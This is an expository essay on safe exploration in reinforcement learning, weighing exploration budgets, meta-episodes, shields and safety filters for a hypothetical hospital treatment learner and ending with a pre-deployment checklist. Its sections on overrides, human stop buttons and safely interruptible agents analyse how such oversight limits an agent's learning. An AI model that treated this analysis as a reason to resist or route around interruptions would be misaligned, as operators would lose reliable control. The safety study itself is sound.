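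Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and how it reached them. It shrinks each screen image to a coarse version so that similar screens share one entry, or *cell*. Then it repeats three steps:

1. It picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for cells it has seldom visited.
2. It returns to that cell without exploring on the way.
3. It explores from there and adds any new cells to the archive.

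The first version of Go-Explore usually returned to a state by loading a saved copy of the game, which is impossible with a hospital patient. In *First return, then explore* (2021), the same group also trained a policy to reach a chosen cell by playing. To handle large state spaces, *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* (2023) replaced the hand-made cells with a learned representation, and *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) used a large pretrained model to choose which archived state to return to.

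The archive covers remote states well because it sends the learner to the least explored places. The resulting mix of states differs from what an optimistic policy would visit, so a regret bound for that policy doesn't carry over. When losses are limited, returning to a state also uses much of the budget. In the corridor, walking back to the second corridor state uses 0.6 of the 0.8 budget, and opening the door could bring the total to 1.0. The meta-episode learner waits until the baseline happens to reach that state, because then the trip uses none of the budget.

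The two approaches could be combined. The equivalence argument for joined runs doesn't depend on how a later episode reaches the target, so the learner may travel there on purpose if it counts what it loses on the way towards the deficit. Suppose some route loses only 0.1 and reaches the second corridor state in half of all episodes. The average wait falls from ten episodes to two, and the learner arrives with a deficit of 0.1, still below its threshold of 0.4. It can then walk on and open the door, losing at most another 0.4, which keeps it within the budget. With continuous states it would still need approximate matching, but steering could bring it much closer to the target than chance would.

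*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs no target. An existing *guide policy* controls the first h steps of each episode, and the learning policy controls the rest. At first, h is close to the full length of the episode. Each time the two policies together perform well enough, h decreases, until the learning policy acts alone. In another version, h is chosen at random for each episode.

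StepMix follows the same order, but it reduces h only as far as its guaranteed value allows. Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning has no such limit and measures progress by performance, so a learner that does well on average may take over earlier even if some episodes go badly. Neither method depends on reaching a particular state, so both orders of control remain possible when states are continuous, although StepMix relies on counts.

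The learner first explores the late states that the guide reaches. In the corridor, if the guide makes the first two moves, it enters the second corridor state in 10 per cent of episodes, and the learner can open the door from there. As with StepMix, the learner can reach states that require an unusual first move only as h falls. A designer who wants the safety of a per-episode limit could combine the random version with a reward deficit. This is essentially the random-start learner proposed for the missing comparison with explore-first.

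### Remembering earlier episodes

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related tasks so it can adapt quickly to a new one. It plays several episodes of the same task and uses its memory of earlier episodes to act better in later ones. Here "meta-episode" usually means the series of complete episodes, treated as one unit during training.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that training such an agent to maximise total reward over the series can teach it to avoid exploring, instead of exploring early and using what it finds later. They give two conditions for this failure: exploration must reduce reward at first, and it must increase reward later only if the agent reliably uses what it has found. An untrained agent can't yet do this, so exploration lowers its total reward. Training therefore makes exploration rarer, and the agent never gets the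 experience it needs to learn to use discoveries.

In one of their tasks, an agent moves around a dark room with hidden objects, each worth a random amount between −4 and 2. A new object is worth −1 on average, but one in three is positive, and these are worth 1 on average. An agent that examines an object once and returns only if it is positive gains an average of 1/3 per later episode, so it takes three episodes to recover the initial loss. In a series of ten episodes, nine remain after the first, so an agent that succeeds in returning only a third of the time just breaks even. Below that rate, training discourages it from examining new objects at all.

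Norman and Clune's remedy, First-Explore, separates the two jobs:

1. An *explore policy* plays an episode, with access to the record of earlier exploratory episodes.
2. An *exploit policy* reads the same record, including the new episode, and plays one episode for reward.
3. If this reward is higher than any so far, training makes the explore policy more likely to act as it did in step 1. The exploit policy learns to repeat its own episodes that equal or beat the previous best.
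4. After training, the researchers try different numbers of exploratory episodes on new tasks and keep the number that gives the highest total reward.

The explore policy isn't trained on the reward it loses while exploring, so it no longer learns to stay put because of early failures to exploit. The table gives average total reward in the tasks where exploring initially lowers reward. RL², VariBAD and HyperX are earlier methods that train a single policy on total reward.

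| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 100 choices | 127.7 | 56.1 | Not compared | Not compared |
| Dark rooms | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Maze with hidden traps | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the bandit task, one option always gives a reward of 0.5. The others average 0 across tasks, but the best of them usually gives more than 0.5. Four of the five RL² agents learned to choose the safe option every time and scored exactly 50. In the maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin in place, so they hit no traps but also collected no treasure. When Norman and Clune removed the initial loss of reward from exploring in the bandit and dark-room tasks, the older methods did much better, which supports their explanation.

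*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. A language model trained with no exploration bonus on bandits and small grids with holes still explored if tasks repeated and its memory was long enough. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the model scored 0.70 on bandits that stayed the same for 30 episodes on average. Its score fell to 0.04 when the bandits changed after about one episode, and to roughly zero when it could remember only 32 tokens, the small units in which it reads its history.

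The two results are compatible. Rentschler and Roberts's bandits had no guaranteed option that would discourage exploration, and falling into a hole brought no negative reward. Their training data also came from random actions, so the agent saw the results of exploration whether or not it would have chosen to explore. The problem Norman and Clune describe requires an agent that collects its own data and can stop exploring. A hospital with a good standard treatment more closely resembles Norman and Clune's bandit, because the safe option is always available and most alternatives are worse.

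Recent work applies the idea to language agents. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* presents MR-Search, which trains a model to search for information and answer the same question several times, writing a reflection after each attempt. Training credits an early attempt with the success of later ones. Removing this credit lowered the average accuracy of the larger of two models on seven question sets from 46.0 to 43.8 per cent. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang et al., 2025) also trains agents to explore across episodes, but they receive true feedback about the state of the task, while MR-Search gets none after training.

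One variant of MR-Search resembles First-Explore. It gives the first two attempts no reward of their own and rewards only the last two, so a wrong early answer is not penalized. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 43.2 per cent on ASearcher, a set of harder questions that need long searches, but fell on all seven easier sets. Freedom to explore seems to help when finding the answer takes several attempts, but to waste effort when the first attempt would usually succeed.

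All these methods give an agent an incentive to explore even when exploring lowers its reward, but they don't correct poor coverage caused by a safety limit. The explore-first learner in the corridor would explore anyway, but the baseline always interrupts it. The memory-based agents aren't interrupted because nothing limits what they may lose in an episode. A wrong answer to a search question harms nobody, but Norman and Clune warn that their explore policy ignores negative rewards, so a robot cook trying out a recipe could endanger people. They suggest adding a safety penalty to the policy's training. In a hospital, all of First-Explore's exploratory episodes would fall on the first few patients.

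Memory could still help if such an agent had to respect a budget in each episode. In the corridor, an explore policy that starts exploring at step 1 never learns what is behind the door, so it never improves the exploit policy's results. An explore policy that follows the baseline until it happens to reach the second corridor state, and then explores, opens the door in one episode out of ten. First-Explore's training would reward the second behaviour if the door is valuable. The agent might then learn when to save its budget without storing a target state or measuring distances, though none of these papers tests this.

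## Judging whether the method is safe to use

A hospital considering meta-episodes has to decide whether its patients fit the method's assumptions and whether the limit on exploration covers the harms that matter to them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that no learner can both keep to the limit and learn well without assumptions about the task. They assume that every policy soon reaches every state, and that no single exploratory action uses more than half the budget. Hospital treatment violates the first assumption, and also violates the second unless someone removes the dangerous actions beforehand.

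### States that never come back

Death and discharge end a patient's treatment, and no policy leads from either to any other state, so a hospital task is not ergodic. But the learner only needs a later patient to reach the target state, and each new patient starts afresh. Similarly, a student who has understood fractions won't lose that understanding, but the next student may start without it.

The reviewer can therefore test a weaker condition. If a share p of baseline patients reach a given state and exploration breaks off there, the learner waits for an average of 1/p patients before it can resume. The regret proof relies on p being at least 1/3, which keeps the average wait to three patients or fewer. If p is 1 per cent, the average wait is 100 patients. Past records give a good estimate of p for common states but not for rare ones. If none of 10,000 patients entered a state, p could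 still be as high as 0.03 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and the average wait would be at least about 3,300 patients.

Waits can also grow as treatment improves. If the re-estimated baseline cuts the share of patients who relapse from 4 to 1 per cent, a learner whose target is the relapsed state will wait for 100 patients on average instead of 25.

In the corridor example, the baseline entered the second corridor state by accident in 10 per cent of episodes. If that chance were zero and turning off at the start still earned 1.0, the learner would walk on twice in the first episode and break off in the second corridor state. No later episode would reach that state, so the learner would follow the baseline from then on. If the door were worthless, total regret would stay at 0.6. If the door were worth 2, regret would be 1.6 in the first episode and 1.0 in each later one, or about 1,001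 over 1,000 episodes, barely more than the regret from using the baseline alone.

This failure harms nobody after the first episode, but because the learner has only one target at a time, a single unreachable state stops it from testing treatments in any of the states that patients do reach. The safety log would show a deficit of zero for every patient, so the only warning would be the time since the last successful search. If a search has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each episode, 95 per cent of searches succeed within 29 episodes, so a much longer wait should trigger an alarm. The designer can then steer the learner towards the target or change to a method such as StepMix that doesn't need to return to a particular state, but dropping the target would bring back coverage bias.

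### Actions that nobody can undo

The learner checks its deficit before each action, but not how much the next action could increase it. With a fresh budget, it takes whatever action the optimistic policy selects, even a lethal one. Only the second assumption rules this out.

Suppose one unit of reward is one patient's survival and the budget is 0.1. The assumption then requires that no single action lower a patient's chance of survival by more than five percentage points. If a drug combination lowers it by 30 points in one condition, the assumption holds only with a budget of at least 0.6, which would allow a patient's chance of survival to fall from 78 per cent to 18. Removing the combination from the learner's list of actions for that condition makes more sense.

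It is hard to know which actions to remove. Clinicians can't use data to decide this for an action nobody has tried, so they have to judge it on other grounds. The designer could also add a check like SOOPER's, but an untried action would usually fail it because the worst plausible harm is high, and the learner would then never find out whether the action was safe.

### Who bears the exploration

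A meta-episode takes the loss that one patient would bear in an uninterrupted run and divides it among several patients. If the loss is a chance of dying, dividing it limits each patient's risk but doesn't reduce the expected number of deaths.

Meta-episodes also change which patients bear the risk of exploration. The first piece of a meta-episode falls on whoever arrives next. Later pieces fall on patients who reach the target state, and late in treatment these are often the patients who have not recovered. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are frail and the target state is a return to shock. If 30 per cent of frail patients (60) and 5 per cent of the others (40) reach that state under the baseline, frail patients make up a fifth of all patients but bear 60 per cent of the resumed exploration.

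Meta-episodes lead to as many exploratory decisions in the shock state, on average, as uninterrupted runs do, because the joined run visits each recorded state with the same probability. But they shift those decisions to different patients. If the recorded state included frailty, a run that began with a robust patient could resume only with another robust patient, and frail patients would again account for about a fifth of the runs. The imbalance therefore comes from leaving frailty out of the state. If frail patients also respond differently to treatment, leaving it out breaks the Markov assumption too and makes the estimates wrong.

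The learner could correct the imbalance by skipping some frail patients before it resumes. If it resumes with only one in six of the frail patients, that leaves 10 of them and 40 others per 1,000. This restores the frail share to a fifth but doubles the average wait from 10 patients to 20.

Minimising regret alone does not lead a learner to do this. Baek (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, studies how the burden of exploration is divided among groups, such as patients of different ages or races. Any policy with the best possible regret gives the least fair division, because it explores on the most disadvantaged groups when it can. Baek also derives fair policies that give up little reward, and illustrates them with the dosing of warfarin, a blood thinner. According to *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022), earlier fairness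 rules for such learners mostly govern how often they choose each treatment and leave open which patients bear the risk.

Groups with few past records may face more exploration. *Signed Exposure* (2026), a paper on systems that direct attention to people, points out that a learner selects people because it is uncertain about them. UCBVI's bonus directs more exploration to groups with few records if the group is part of the recorded state. One remedy in the paper is to estimate the burden on each group and divide the exploration to equalise it.

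Consent is harder to arrange for a meta-episode learner than for a trial that concentrates exploration on a few people, who can agree to it on admission. The learner selects patients in the middle of treatment, when they may be unconscious, so the hospital has to ask everyone in advance. Refusals lengthen the wait for a suitable patient, but they don't bias the joined run if the recorded state contains everything that affects the outcome.

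### Exploring for this patient or for later ones

Exploration sometimes benefits the person who undergoes it. A doctor who gives a patient a small test dose can use the result for the rest of that patient's treatment. But a learner that tries an unproven dose to improve its estimates mainly helps later patients. The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah discussed this distinction in an online exchange about the meaning of "safe exploration", and Hubinger adopted Shah's terms for it. *Within-episode exploration* seeks information that the agent can use in the same episode. *Across-episode exploration* collects data from many episodes to find out where the reward is.

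Ordinary training rewards the first kind. The second needs an explicit incentive, such as UCBVI's bonus, and can lower the reward of the episode in which it happens. Hubinger argued that research on safe exploration is really about reducing this loss of reward, which is also the purpose of an exploration budget. Shah replied that machine-learning researchers use the term to mean preventing what an engineer would consider accidents, for example by training a self-driving car without any collisions.

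Shah asked for a case that fits one definition but not the other. Hubinger, who doubted that "accidental mistake" was a meaningful concept, didn't offer one. The corridor may be such a case. Explore-first and meta-episodes keep to the same limit there, but only the meta-episode learner finds out what is behind the door. Switching from explore-first to meta-episodes improves exploration across episodes but doesn't make the limit any safer.

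Alex Ray, who worked on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for testing safe exploration, expected the two kinds of exploration to merge. Ray thought episode boundaries would probably become obsolete, since people learn without them. Shah answered that it would still matter whether training itself rewards the exploration. In a hospital where each admission is an episode, episode boundaries also determine what the limit protects. With a budget of 0.1 per admission, a patient admitted five times could lose 0.5 in total. To limit the patient's total loss, the deficit has to carry over from one stay to the next.

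### What the budget leaves out

Hubinger was also concerned about agents that explore to pursue the goal they already have, but never to find out whether it is the right goal. An optimistic learner has a simple version of this problem, because it looks only for information about the reward its designers specified. In the sepsis experiment of Xu and colleagues, the reward was positive if the patient survived and negative if they died. A treatment that saved as many lives but left more survivors on dialysis would have no deficit under this reward, so better coverage of the states wouldn't help the learner avoid it.

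The reward can also miss harm that comes after the period it covers. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar problem with a *shield*, a monitor that blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high. In one task, an agent chose between two roads of 100 steps each. One road was safe, and the other gave a higher reward but carried a risk at every step. When the shield calculated risk over the next 75 steps or fewer, the trained agent took the risky road, and 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps, the agent took the safe road.

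Because the budget limits expected losses, it permits rare disasters. A treatment that kills one patient in 1,000 has a true loss of 0.001. If 50,000 patients each received it once, about 50 would die, yet each patient's true loss would be within a budget of 0.1. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to limits on expected cost and requires certain failures to have a probability of zero.

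The budget also does not limit total losses. At 0.1 for each of 50,000 patients, it would allow up to 5,000 more deaths than under the baseline. The actual number should be far lower, since most patients in a long search receive only the baseline treatment. A hospital should still set its own cap on total losses and stop the trial if losses reach it.

A poor baseline weakens the limit too. If usual care saves 78 per cent of patients and a baseline re-estimated early on saves only 70 per cent, a budget of 0.1 lets a patient's chances fall to 60 per cent without a recorded violation. The warm-up episodes in the sepsis experiment were random. If a hospital collected its first data in the same way, by choosing treatments at random, the limit would not protect those patients at all, so the hospital should start from existing records.

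Finally, the guarantee holds only if the confidence bounds are valid. They can fail if the Markov assumption is wrong or if the designer uses a smaller bonus than the proof requires. Any hospital of realistic size would have to use a smaller bonus. Xu and colleagues report that their learner kept to the limit "most of the time" in the sepsis experiment, a weaker result than the theorem guarantees.

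### What an override keeps the learner from finding out

Budgets, shields and human operators with a stop button all let the learner act until something looks wrong, then take control. This also limits the data the learner can collect. If a guard always steps in at the same point, the learner never gets data on what it would have done next, however long training continues.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, bound the resulting loss. Their algorithm, SAILR, hands control to a backup policy when a proposed action looks too risky. Let P be the probability that SAILR would override the best policy at some point. Apart from ordinary learning error, the learned policy's total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most 2P times the highest possible total reward. If P is 5 per cent, the shortfall is at most 10 per cent of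 that maximum. Wagener and colleagues explain that overriding actions limits where the agent can explore, and they expect the same problem in any algorithm that intervenes.

When P is zero, the bound allows no such loss. Oh and colleagues prove a similar result for a perfect safety filter, which changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. An agent that trains behind this filter can eventually do as well as the best safe policy. In simulations, their filtered agents had no violations and performed at least as well as unfiltered ones. But the filter has to stay on after training, and someone has to know the exact safe set in advance, which no hospital does for its treatments. A budget also causes interruptions because of earlier losses, even when the next action is harmless. In the corridor with a door worth 2,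 the explore-first rule overrides the best policy in every episode.

A shield based on imperfect knowledge can block good actions. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that errors in a shield can rule out actions that are both safe and optimal. The cautious shield of Brorholt and colleagues blocks an action if its highest plausible risk exceeds the limit. If the limit is 20 per cent and the data put the risk between 10 and 30 per cent, the shield blocks the action. It therefore treats a little-tested action the same way as one known to be dangerous.

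Brorholt and colleagues ran five simulated tasks, with 100 runs per setting. Their agents normally took a random action in 5 per cent of steps, even if the shield would have blocked it. When the researchers limited these random actions to ones the shield allowed, agents that had found one acceptable route eventually stopped trying new actions, and in two tasks they missed better routes. In an aircraft task, this restriction didn't produce a safer policy, because the shield had too little data on the alternatives to let the agent leave an imperfect early route.

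A gap in what the learner knows may not show until someone removes the guard. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports an experiment with a two-player version of the game Snake. After training, each agent played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, with a penalty for each blocked move | 776 | 919 |

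The agents did about equally well while the shield was on. Without it, those that had trained with it won fewer games because they hadn't learned to avoid collisions as well as the others had. Penalising blocked moves reduced the difference by less than half. A hospital that lifted its limit at the end of a trial would take a similar risk in any state where the baseline had always taken over.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) studies interruptions by human operators. El Mhamdi and colleagues require the learner to keep trying every action in every state infinitely often, so they let some interruptions fail. On one of their schedules, the share that fails at step t can be 1/log t, or 11 per cent at step 10,000. They designed this for the worst case and expect that real systems could use a lower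 share. But in a hospital, every failed interruption would leave a patient unprotected. With meta-episodes, the guard can take over every time because the learner can resume from the same state later.

### Questions to settle before deployment

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Will later patients reach the states where exploration stops? | The share of baseline patients who reach each of these states, and a written plan for targets that don't recur |
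| Could one action use more than half the budget? | A clinical review of every permitted action in every condition, with reasons for allowing untried ones |
| Does the recorded state contain what affects the outcome? | A comparison of patients who reach the same state by different routes and then receive the same treatment |
| Does the reward include lasting harm? | Follow-up of survivors after discharge, to see whether patients with equal rewards fare equally well |
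| Is the baseline at least as good as usual care? | A pessimistic estimate of the baseline's value that is no lower than the results of usual care |
| Does the limit hold with the bonus that the program will really use? | At least 59 simulated runs without a violation, judged by the simulator's true values |
| Who bears the exploration? | Exploratory decisions and estimated losses by age, severity and other groups, and by person across repeated admissions |
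| How much harm could the whole trial do? | A cap on total losses and rare disasters, with an independent group that can stop the trial |
| Does the learner get the data that the guard prevents? | Counts of each interrupted action by state and step, which should rise as the trial goes on |
| Would a simpler method do as well? | A simulation on the hospital's own task that includes explore-first and random-start learners with the same budget |
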